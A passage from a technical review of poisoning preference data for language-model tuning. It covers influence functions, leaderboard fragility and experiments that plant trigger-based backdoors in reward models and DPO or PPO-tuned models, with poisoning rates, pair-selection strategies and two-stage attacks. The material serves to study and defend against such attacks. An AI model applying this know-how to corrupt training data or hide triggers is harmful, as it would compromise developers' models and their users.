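Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, try to identify individual wrong labels instead of correcting for an overall error rate. Their method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 uses the label as given, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between lowering the weights of labels that strongly conflict with the model's preferences and refitting the model. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 wherever the model's preference matches the label or conflicts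 with it only mildly. When Luo and colleagues tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the share of flips rose. It also exceeded the win rate of ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, plausibly because those also contain errors.

They also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. If the developer knows the true margin d between two answers and considers a flip as likely as not, the best possible test on a single label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n comparisons requires margins of about ln n, or 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons. At that margin, an honest annotator would choose the worse answer only once in 100,000 comparisons. The contractors for InstructGPT disagreed far more often, so many real comparisons must have far smaller margins,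 and an attacker can hide flips among them. Each hidden flip still shifts the gradient by the full βv, although flips on pairs with small margins mostly push the policy in directions about which the honest labels provide little information.

In a linear model, the method provably recovers the right preference direction and detects flips with large enough margins, even when a fixed share of labels is flipped and the flips' positions depend on the prompts and answers in any way. But the proof assumes that the honest margins grow faster than ln n and that the initial DPO fit already points in roughly the right direction. A targeted attacker tries to make the second assumption false. In the 30% targeted attack on Stanford Human Preferences, plain DPO started at the reference, about 20 from the clean parameters, and ended about 31 from them. If the initial fit points the wrong way, the method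 will tend to treat the false labels as correct and reverse the honest ones.

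## Influence functions: estimating the effect of particular labels

An influence function estimates how particular corrupted labels would change a particular trained model, without retraining it. Stability caps and certificates instead describe the worst that any set of corrupted labels could do. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. An attacker can use them to choose which labels to flip, and a developer can use them to look for labels already flipped.

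### Deriving the estimate

Let S(θ) be the loss summed over all training pairs, plus any penalty, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise it. The gradient of S is zero at θ*. Corrupting some labels adds a term C(θ) to the loss, equal to the new losses on those pairs minus the old ones. To introduce the corruption gradually, multiply C by a number t that rises from 0 to 1. At each t, the minimum θ(t) satisfies

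∇S(θ(t)) + t · ∇C(θ(t)) = 0.

Differentiating this condition with respect to t at t = 0 gives the rate at which the minimum starts to move. Extending that rate in a straight line to t = 1 gives the influence estimate:

change in θ ≈ −H⁻¹ ∇C(θ*).

Here H is the Hessian of S at θ*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The corrupted labels affect the parameters through the gradient ∇C, and the inverse Hessian converts that gradient into a change in the parameters. A gradient of the same size moves the model further in directions where the loss is flatter.

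For a linear reward model under the Bradley-Terry loss, a flip changes the gradient by v, the feature difference between the preferred and rejected answers. The estimate for one flip is therefore −H⁻¹v, where

H = Σ σ(mᵢ)σ(−mᵢ)vᵢvᵢᵀ + the curvature of the penalty,

and mᵢ is the margin on pair i. The margin on any other pair, with feature difference u, changes by about −uᵀH⁻¹v. For a neural reward model, v becomes the difference between the gradients of the two answers' rewards.

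Most studies of influence functions estimate the effect of deleting examples, but deleting a pair can matter much less than flipping it. Deleting a pair changes the gradient by σ(−m)v, while flipping it changes the gradient by v. If the reward model gives the recorded label a probability of 95%, deletion changes the gradient by 0.05v, one-twentieth as much as flipping. The pairs whose deletion matters most are therefore not always the most damaging to flip.

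### How curvature makes the estimate wrong

The influence-function estimate is easy to check when every comparison is between the same two answers, because the only parameter is then the reward difference and its exact fitted value is a logarithm.

| Split before | Split after | Flips | Predicted change | Exact change | Curvature before | Curvature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 400 | 590 to 410 | 10 | −0.0417 | −0.0415 | 240 | 242 |
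| 990 to 10 | 980 to 20 | 10 | −1.01 | −0.70 | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| 990 to 10 | 999 to 1 | 9 | +0.91 | +2.31 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

With 600 wins in 1,000, the curvature barely changes and the prediction is nearly exact. With 990 wins, ten flips against the majority double the curvature, so each flip moves the minimum less than the one before, from 0.096 for the first to 0.052 for the tenth. In the estimate, however, all ten flips have about the same effect as the first.

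The estimate is too low when flips favour the majority. As the dissenting labels disappear, the loss becomes flatter and each flip has a larger effect, so the actual change is two and a half times the prediction. Flipping the last dissenting label would leave the loss with no finite minimum, yet the estimate for ten flips is only +1.01. An attacker who flips the labels of a small honest minority can therefore do far more damage than an influence estimate suggests.

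### What an estimate can prove

The actual shift can exceed an influence estimate, because the estimate uses the curvature at one point and the curvature may be lower elsewhere. The uniform stability cap for log-linear policies uses the same gradient change from the flipped labels, but replaces the measured curvature with λ, the lowest curvature possible at any point under the penalty.

If a developer flips the labels that an influence estimate selects, retrains the model and measures the shift, the worst-case shift must be at least that large. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) point out in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that one extra fit is enough to give an exact lower bound. The bound holds even if the estimate was inaccurate, because the estimate only determined which labels to flip.

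A stability guarantee gives an upper bound on the worst-case shift, and retraining on the attacked labels gives a lower bound. The two bounds nearly meet in the earlier example of 100 flips under a strong penalty, but in the 160,000-pair experiment they were too far apart to narrow down the worst case much. Training deep networks is also random, so the developer has to compare several runs with and without the flips to be sure that the flips caused the shift.

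### Changing many labels at once

An attack usually involves many labels. The influence estimate for a group of labels is the sum of the individual estimates, which takes little compute but ignores how the labels interact.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the sum of individual influence estimates on logistic regression with five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. They tried to make the estimates fail, for example by grouping points with similar features or points that all pushed one test prediction the same way. The estimates often got the size of a group's effect wrong, but they ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99 with the measured effects of deleting the groups.

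The estimates mostly understated the effect of deletion. Deleting points removes their curvature as well as their gradients, but the estimate doesn't account for the lost curvature, which leaves the remaining loss flatter. In the earlier example, 100 flipped DPO pairs share no features with the rest of the data. Under the weak penalty of λ = 0.00001, deleting them all would move the policy 5.2, back to the reference, but the summed influence estimate is only 2.9. A Newton step, which recalculates the curvature without the deleted pairs, gives the right answer in this case, and Koh and colleagues found it accurate in most of their experiments.

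For adding points, the error reverses and the estimate tends to be too large. Neither rule applies to label flips. With a linear reward, a flip leaves the curvature at any given parameters unchanged, so the Newton step equals the influence estimate. The error comes entirely from the change in curvature as the parameters move. A further step from the new position corrects for this, improving the estimate for the 990 to 10 split from −1.01 to −0.74.

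The good rankings are an empirical finding, and no theorem guarantees them. Koh and colleagues constructed datasets on which the estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs, and others on which the two hardly correlate. An attacker who writes the training text could try to create such a dataset.

Koh and colleagues also examined groups that resemble the contributions of a single annotator. In MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they estimated the effect of each crowdworker's examples on a linear classifier. The rank correlation between these estimates and the actual effects measured by retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the type of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence on test performance. Deleting all 35,000 examples from the most prolific worker and retraining the classifier made its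 overall test performance worse.

### Searching for the few decisive points

Because the estimates can be added together, the group of a given size with the largest estimated effect is easy to find. Broderick and colleagues developed this search for economists who want to know whether a study's conclusion depends on a handful of observations. Checking every possible group is impractical. With 400 observations, there are more than a billion ways to remove four, and testing them at one per second would take over 33 years.

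The method gives every observation a weight of 1 and calculates how fast a result, such as a policy's estimated benefit, changes as each weight falls. It then removes the observations that should shift the result most in a chosen direction and refits the model. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,500 changed whether the loans appeared to raise or lower average profits. In a study of health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other results held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

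A large sample doesn't prevent this sensitivity. Standard errors shrink as data accumulate because random errors average out, but the bias from removing the least favourable 1% of the data doesn't. Broderick and colleagues show that the sensitivity depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data, and that it can be high even when the statistical model is correct and there are no extreme outliers.

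Huang and colleagues applied this search to Bradley-Terry rankings of language models, including the Chatbot Arena ranking in which deleting two votes changed the leader. They refitted the ranking after every search, so each change of leader in the table is exact.

| Ranking | Judge | Comparisons | Deletions that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
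| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |

The search might have missed even smaller sets, because several points can mask one another. None of them looks influential alone, but deleting them together would change the result. Each ranking is therefore at least as fragile as the deletions in the table show.

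Deleting votes at random has much less effect. Randomly deleting 1% of the human Chatbot Arena votes, or about 575 votes, left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials, and the same test never changed the leader in the other eight rankings. Chatbot Arena also publishes rankings that treat models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. In that version, deleting 29 votes was enough to change which models shared first place.

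The influence formula explains why the two decisive votes were losses to much weaker models. A vote that the fitted scores already predict has almost no influence, while an upset has nearly the most a single vote can have, so deleting an upset changes the scores most. Huang and colleagues showed the two pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which disagreed with the human voter both times. An attacker who can flip votes doesn't need to find upsets, because a flip has the full effect whatever the original result. Flipping these two votes would also have changed the leader, since each flip replaces a loss with a win.

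### From a leaderboard to a tuned model

The leader changed so easily mainly because the top two models were nearly tied. After Huang and colleagues removed all the second-placed model's matches, changing the leader required deleting 38 votes instead of two. Removing the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes.

A tiny change in scores can reorder a ranking, but a tuned policy usually responds more smoothly. Suppose a model has played 5,000 matches, each with an 80% chance of winning. With its opponents' scores fixed, the curvature for its own score is 800, and deleting a loss changes the gradient by 0.8, so deleting two losses raises the score by about 0.002. If the scores were rewards for two answers and β were 0.1, this would change the odds between the answers by only about 2%.

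A system that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward is more like a leaderboard. A few corrupted labels can decide which of two nearly tied answers a user sees. But honest annotators consider such answers about equally good, so the swap usually does little harm. To make a clearly harmful answer win, an attacker has to overcome a much larger gap in reward, which takes many more labels unless few honest labels are relevant to the prompt.

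The leaderboard results show that a Bradley-Terry fit to tens of thousands of real preferences can depend on a few of them, and that tests with random errors will not reveal this. The results don't show how a label affects prompts other than its own. Each model on a leaderboard has a separate score, while a reward model uses shared features to judge answers that no annotator compared. In that setting, a trigger or a rare topic becomes dangerous, and training a deep network replaces the exact refit.

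### Estimates for deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. On a network small enough for an exact Hessian, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Weight decay improves the estimates for the same reason that it improves stability. Widening the network's layers from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For a much larger image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 on both test images they tried.

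Part of that last failure comes from the comparison itself. Removing one photograph from 1.2 million has a tiny effect, while training for two more passes on all the data changed the loss on one test image by 0.68. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of removing groups instead, because a larger change would stand out from this noise.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three causes. First, retraining starts from the original initial parameters, so it can reach a different minimum from the one near the trained model. Second, practical estimates add a constant to the Hessian to make it invertible, which in effect holds the new parameters close to the old ones. Third, developers often stop training before it converges, so retraining mixes the effect of deleting an example with the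 effect of further training. The straight-line extrapolation and the approximate matrix inverse contributed much less.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates approximate a more local effect than that of full retraining. This effect, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, is what happens if one starts from the trained model and raises the loss on a chosen example, while penalising changes to the parameters and to the model's predictions on the training data. On five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the influence estimates had correlations of between 0.81 and 0.99 with this function, but between −0.55 and 0.45 with full retraining.

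A developer who unknowingly trains on flipped preference labels does so from the start of tuning, so the damage results from a full training run rather than a small adjustment to a finished model. An influence function's local estimate can still help find suspicious labels, a use that Bae and colleagues defend, but it poorly predicts how far an attack would move the model. They also found that the extrapolation error rises sharply as more examples are removed.

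Most later work on language models adopts this local interpretation, including *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), Choi, Heo and colleagues use the local response as their reference for groups. They warn that a group's total influence can be near zero either because no member matters or because large effects cancel out. An annotator who mixes harmful labels with helpful ones could look harmless by that measure. Their method splits a group into clusters and uses the group's own curvature to adjust each cluster's weight. It predicts the local response better than the plain sum does.

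Influence estimates have had mixed results in tests on language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked its estimates by training 270 models of 67 million parameters each with different groups of sentences removed. It warns that the scores may not predict the size of the effect, and that they can miss redundant examples, which have a measurable effect only when all of them are removed. Redundancy is a particular problem with coordinated attacks, since dozens of corrupted labels may all train the model toward the same behavior. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled data to test three common approximations of the Hessian. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

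The most accurate forecasts come from *MAGIC* (2025), which avoids the local approximation. It differentiates the outcome of the whole training run with respect to the weight of each training example, and it fixes the randomness of training so that the same data always produce the same model. In a test on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it predicted the losses that would result from removing random 1% subsets of the instruction-tuning data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses after retraining, while existing methods did no better than chance. This is strong evidence that first-order (straight-line) estimates can work for large models. But the removals were random, and first-order estimates are less reliable for the larger, more coordinated change that an attacker makes by flipping chosen labels.

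### Finding biased labels in a reward model's data

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to preference labels. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, as a reward model on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then estimated how much each label raised or lowered the loss on a small set of trusted pairs.

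The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains only a small set of added parameters, but that set still contained 42 million, far too many to invert the Hessian exactly. Min and colleagues used an existing method, DataInf, which approximates the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one for each training pair, then averages their inverses instead of inverting their average. They also compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. With this compression, processing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, compared with 29 for DataInf alone.

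Averaging the inverses can badly distort the size of an estimate. In the one-parameter example with 990 wins in 1,000 and a constant of 0.001 added to the average curvature, this shortcut gives an answer about ten times too large. The ranking of labels stays the same in that example because, with only one parameter, every label's score grows by the same factor. With many parameters the ranking can change too, so the method has to be judged by what it detects.

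Min and colleagues planted two kinds of labeller bias. In one experiment they flipped 984 labels (6.56%) to favour longer answers. In the other they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. The trusted set for the length experiment had 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was concise, and the set for the sycophancy experiment had 171 pairs in which the better answer was helpful without being sycophantic.

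The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing would give 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on the model's uncertainty or on distance from the trusted pairs. At the same false alarm rate, they also detected more flipped labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy, and more than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, by 25.6% for length and 11.9% for sycophancy. Both models are now old, and a current one might do better.

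The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers examined the 100 most suspicious labels in the original data and judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. They judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct and the other 15 ties, so automatically reversing every suspicious label would introduce many new errors.

A second experiment tested whether the scores could guide a non-expert towards an expert's standards. Both annotators were simulated, and each judged answers by a differently weighted sum of existing human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The expert labelled 432 pairs and the non-expert 8,218. Influence scores separated the non-expert's labels into those that helped the reward model predict the expert's choices and those that hurt it. A standard classifier then used this split to adjust the non-expert's weights. Agreement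 between the two annotators' labels rose by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. Two distance-based methods lowered both agreement and accuracy.

The simulation is much simpler than real annotation, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. Its annotators agree on every rating and differ only in how they weigh those ratings. The non-expert also learns from thousands of scores at once. In addition, a dishonest annotator would not want to improve.

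Detection depends heavily on which trusted pairs are used. As few as 50 were enough, but taking them from a different dataset lowered the detection score for length bias from 0.80 to 0.62. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes a related criticism of influence functions for DPO, which is that their scores rely on the validation set being a perfect guide to how the model will behave elsewhere, so a pair with a high score is not necessarily good data.

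This dependence means that influence estimates can miss backdoors. In a linear reward model, a corrupted label changes the margin on a trusted pair by −uᵀH⁻¹v. If the trigger's features appear in none of the honest or trusted pairs, this change is zero, and the label looks harmless however strongly it affects triggered prompts. A developer who has already seen the harmful behaviour can add a triggered prompt to the trusted set and trace the labels behind it, but until then they don't know which prompt to add.

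## Experiments that corrupt preference data

Researchers who plant the corruption themselves know the trigger, which a developer looking for a hidden backdoor does not, so they can train on the corrupted data and measure what changes. Since 2023, several groups have done this with reward models and with language models tuned by RLHF or DPO. They have found that reward models are easy to corrupt. Changing the tuned model often takes more corrupted data, and how much more depends on the tuning method and on whether the model already produces the unwanted answers.

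### Corrupting the reward model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, ends each with a trigger word and labels the more harmful of two answers as better. To simulate this, they took about 42,500 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's public data, added the trigger to a random share of the prompts and reversed the labels on those pairs. These count as injected pairs, although the answers stayed the same.

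They built the reward models from LLaMA-2, Meta's family of open language models, and measured how often the answer the original annotator preferred got the higher reward. For the triggered test, they added the trigger to every test prompt and kept the original labels.

| Poisoning rate | 7 billion parameters, clean prompts | 7 billion, triggered | 13 billion, clean prompts | 13 billion, triggered |
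|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The clean reward model disagrees with 27% of the labels, so a model that reversed all its judgements on triggered prompts would score about 27% on them, not zero. Poisoning 212 pairs (0.5%) moved the smaller model two-thirds of the way to this complete reversal, and poisoning 5% moved it nearly all the way. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the poisoning.

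Six other triggers, one of them a single token, gave similar results. Poisoning only the pairs with the largest gap in harmfulness, or only pairs about murder, worked worse than random selection at a poisoning rate of 0.5% but better at 3%.

An attacker who only flips labels can also corrupt a reward model with few pairs if the goal is narrow. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested attacks meant to promote or demote chosen outcomes in three domains: simulated control tasks, recommendations, and the safety of a language model's answers. In the most extreme case, a safety reward model built on LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded nearly every time. More typically, the best attacks had to flip 1% to 10% of the labels to get close to 100% success, and results varied widely between domains and even between environments within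 a domain.

One of the two types of attack flips the labels on the pairs most similar to the target outcome. It often did as well as a more elaborate gradient-based method, and sometimes much better. Its success fits the earlier two-prompt example, in which flips did far more damage on the prompt with few honest labels.

Attackers who write the answers themselves don't need a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen company, group or organisation in a positive or negative light. They used another language model to rewrite good answers to include the mention, then added pairs that favoured the rewritten answers. The added pairs came to 1% of the 349,000 pairs in Stanford Human Preferences and 4.6% of the 44,000 in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

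On Anthropic's data, a clean reward model scored the planted answer above the original good answer 22% of the time on average. After poisoning, the rate rose to 88%, although no training pair had compared those two kinds of answer. On the Stanford data, the rate rose from 65% to 90%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% in both cases.

### Why the tuned model can resist

To succeed, an attack on RLHF must corrupt the reward model and then, in the second stage, change what the language model writes. For that stage, Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They then used a clean reward model to score the tuned model's answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger.

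The backdoor appeared in the tuned model only when at least about 5% of the pairs were poisoned. That is roughly 2,100 pairs, ten times the number that took the reward model most of the way to reversal. The backdoor was stronger at 10%. A rate of 3% was enough if PPO made a second pass through the data, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough if all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, but that backdoor worked mostly on prompts about murder.

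Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates a few bad labels because it has to cope with honest annotators who often disagree. This doesn't fit their own results very well, since only the reward model learns from the labels, and poisoning 0.5% of them was enough to corrupt it. Their other explanation, that the attacker can't write the answers PPO trains on, is more convincing. The language model has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it. A higher poisoning rate also puts more triggered prompts into the PPO stage, which gives the language model more chances to produce one.

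*Best-of-Venom* provides some evidence for this second explanation. In each of three rounds, its tuning method draws 32 answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the language model on the answers it kept. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more common with each round and reached at least 10% of prompts. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Ten of the twelve attacks that aimed for positive mentions ended with the mention in at least 95% of the selected answers. Negative mentions were harder to plant, and five of the attacks that aimed for them ended at 3% or less.

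Every attack succeeded when the starting model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. A threshold of that size is plausible. If each answer has a 5.3% chance of containing the mention, at least one in a batch of 32 will contain it 82% of the time, so a corrupted reward model can usually select one that does. At 0.1%, a batch contains the mention only 3% of the time, so the reward model can select it for very few prompts, however highly it scores such answers.

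In these experiments, the attacker had also planted answers in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference tuning in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When the researchers instead used a clean reward model to select from the poisoned language model's answers, few of the selected answers contained the mention until most of the available answers did. They therefore recommend taking the data for the two stages from separate sources. They only simulated this defence, since they didn't retrain the language model on the selected answers.

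Reinforcement learning can amplify a habit the model already has after a much smaller change in the reward model. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to make LLaMA-7B write longer, and therefore more expensive, answers by flipping labels alone. They chose pairs in which the shorter answer had been preferred, discarded those where a flip would most harm safety training, and flipped the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

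At a poisoning rate of 5%, the reward model preferred the longer answer in 50% of test pairs, up from 42%. That made it only neutral about length, but after PPO the language model's answers were 36% longer on average, and longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts. When the same number of flips was applied to randomly selected pairs in which the longer answer had lost, answers were longer on 57% of prompts. The supervised fine-tuning data were clean, so the flips alone caused the change. Every language model already writes answers of varying length, so PPO only needed to reinforce the longer ones.

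Even this attack had no effect at 1% corruption and needed at least 3%. The share of answers that a separate model judged harmful also rose, from 7.4% to 9.9%. Without the step that protected safety training, the answers became longer still, but 16.7% of them were judged harmful.

Wang and colleagues also built a backdoor without changing any text, by flipping labels only on questions that began with "How". The tuned model then wrote longer answers than the clean model on 70% of such questions, compared with 54% of other prompts. Because this trigger occurs naturally in prompts, the attack needs only label flips, so theorems about label flips apply to it. The trigger is less precise than an invented word, since the behaviour also spread to prompts without it.

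### Corrupting two stages at once

The reward model looks much less dangerous on its own in a test on newer models. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion. As in Rando and Tramèr's attack, they added a trigger phrase to prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and reversed the labels. They then counted how many answers to harmful test questions complied, which is a more direct measure than a reward score.

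Poisoning only the reward model's data, even 5% of it, produced almost no harmful answers after PPO. Poisoning only the supervised data, by corrupting 2% of the examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, gave the attack a success rate of over 90% before preference tuning, but clean tuning by PPO or DPO then reduced it to almost zero. Poisoning both stages left a backdoor that survived PPO on every model except the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B.

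This result is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's success at 5%. They also used the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning, "out of simplicity", but they say the attack works without it. Sanderson and colleagues used different models and settings, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show how much the poisoned supervised data contributed. The 2026 result is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes gives the unwanted answer. Poisoned supervised examples supply those answers, and the corrupted reward model then keeps clean tuning from suppressing them.

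The order of the training stages also matters. When Sanderson and colleagues tuned Llama-3 with clean DPO before PPO, the backdoor from supervised fine-tuning became too weak for a corrupted reward model to revive, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived into the PPO stage. A developer who tests each dataset separately can therefore miss an attack that depends on two of them. A clean stage between them can reduce the danger.

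In another experiment, two attackers with different triggers independently poisoned different training stages. With DPO as the second stage, both triggers made Llama-3's answers worse, but the DPO trigger had far more effect and dominated when a prompt contained both. With PPO as the second stage, the trigger from the supervised stage had no measurable effect and the PPO trigger had very little.

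### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

DPO trains directly on the answers in the dataset, so an attacker can supply the unwanted answer instead of waiting for the model to produce it. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2025) concludes that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to create a backdoor in a model trained with DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. The paper includes no PPO experiments and takes its PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr, who reported 5% for random poisoning and one pass of training. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the DPO figure is for specially chosen pairs and several passes.

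To choose those pairs, the attacker first trains a clean model with DPO and then poisons the pairs with the largest margins. This could help because, for a log-linear policy, the margin is βv · (θ − θ₀). The pairs with the largest margins are therefore those whose feature differences point most strongly in the direction that clean training moved the policy, and reversing their labels pushes directly against what the model learned. This explains the choice only roughly, since the poisoned pairs also contain a trigger and the real networks are not log-linear.

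The table shows GPT-4's average harmfulness ratings (on a scale from 1 to 5) for the triggered answers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

| Poisoning rate | Random pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Chosen pairs, 2 passes | Chosen pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
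| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

When the poisoned pairs were picked at random, poisoning 0.5% of the data had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%, and a clear effect appeared only at about 4%, close to the threshold for PPO. Poisoning 0.5% using selected pairs matched poisoning 4% at random, but only after five passes over the data. On Mistral 7B, another open model, poisoning 0.5% was much less effective. The gap between its triggered and untriggered answers, scored with a clean reward model, was at most 1.9 points, compared with up to 4.6 points when 1% was poisoned.

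The attacker also needs a good copy of the target model. Hardly any of the most effective pairs for poisoning LLaMA-2 were among the most effective for Mistral or Gemma, though those two shared 22% of their top 0.5%. Poisoning was more effective with a smaller β.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO much harder to corrupt without a trigger. An attacker who only flipped labels, and wanted the model to become harmful in general, had to flip 25% of them, even when choosing which pairs to flip, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Wu, Wang and colleagues also only flipped labels, but needed just 0.3% in their most extreme case. They attacked a reward model and aimed for a specific outcome, whereas an attack on all harmful requests has to overcome the honest labels on every harmful topic.

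Sanderson and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more fairly, because they poisoned random pairs from the same dataset for both. With DPO alone, Qwen3 1.7B complied with 92.8% of triggered harmful requests at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and with all of them at 2%. Poisoning only the reward model at a rate of 5% had almost no effect on PPO. These results suggest that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, the opposite of what Nika and colleagues concluded from their bounds for linear models.

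The attack on DPO needed fewer corrupted examples when it also poisoned the supervised data. Corrupting 0.5% of the supervised refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100% success. The paper describes this as splitting a fixed total of 1.5%, but the two percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so this description greatly understates the effect of each supervised example. There were 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 23, while 1% of the preference data is about 425 pairs. The combined attack therefore used around 450 corrupted examples, compared with nearly 640 when the attacker corrupted 1.5% of the preference data alone.

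DPO doesn't always turn a planted preference into behaviour. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tried to make models criticise AI whenever a prompt was about AI. In a test reported in October 2026, 10% of the DPO pairs preferred a critical answer to a similar one without the criticism. The attacker wrote text as well as labels, and the trigger was a topic rather than a particular phrase.

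| Model | Prefers the planted answer, before | After | Critical answers to new prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

The first two columns give the share of poisoned training pairs on which the model assigned the critical answer a higher probability than the other answer. Both models learned to do this on almost every pair, but they seldom criticised AI in their own answers. The researchers suggest that this is because DPO trains only the relative probability of two answers. Suppose a critical answer has a probability of 0.1% and the neutral one 10%. DPO can reverse their order by lowering the neutral answer to 0.05%, and the model will still almost always write something other than the critical answer.

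Part of the gap may also come from the models failing to generalise, since the preference figures come from pairs they had trained on and the behaviour figures come from new prompts. Each setting had only one run. In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples gave success rates of 82% to 100% on other tasks, with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters and poisoning rates of 2% to 10%.

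It is unclear why this attack was so much weaker than Sanderson and colleagues' attack on DPO, which succeeded every time at 2%. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can still answer them, so a backdoor may only have to switch off the refusal, whereas criticising AI without being asked is a new behaviour that the model has to learn. The models, training settings and triggers also differed, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

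### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) makes the widest comparison of models. It tests two attacks on DPO, both triggered by an everyday question at the end of the prompt. The first, content injection, rewrites preferred answers in 3% of Anthropic's pairs to mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. The second, alignment deterioration, swaps the labels on 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Both attacks change the prompts, but only the first changes the text of the answers.

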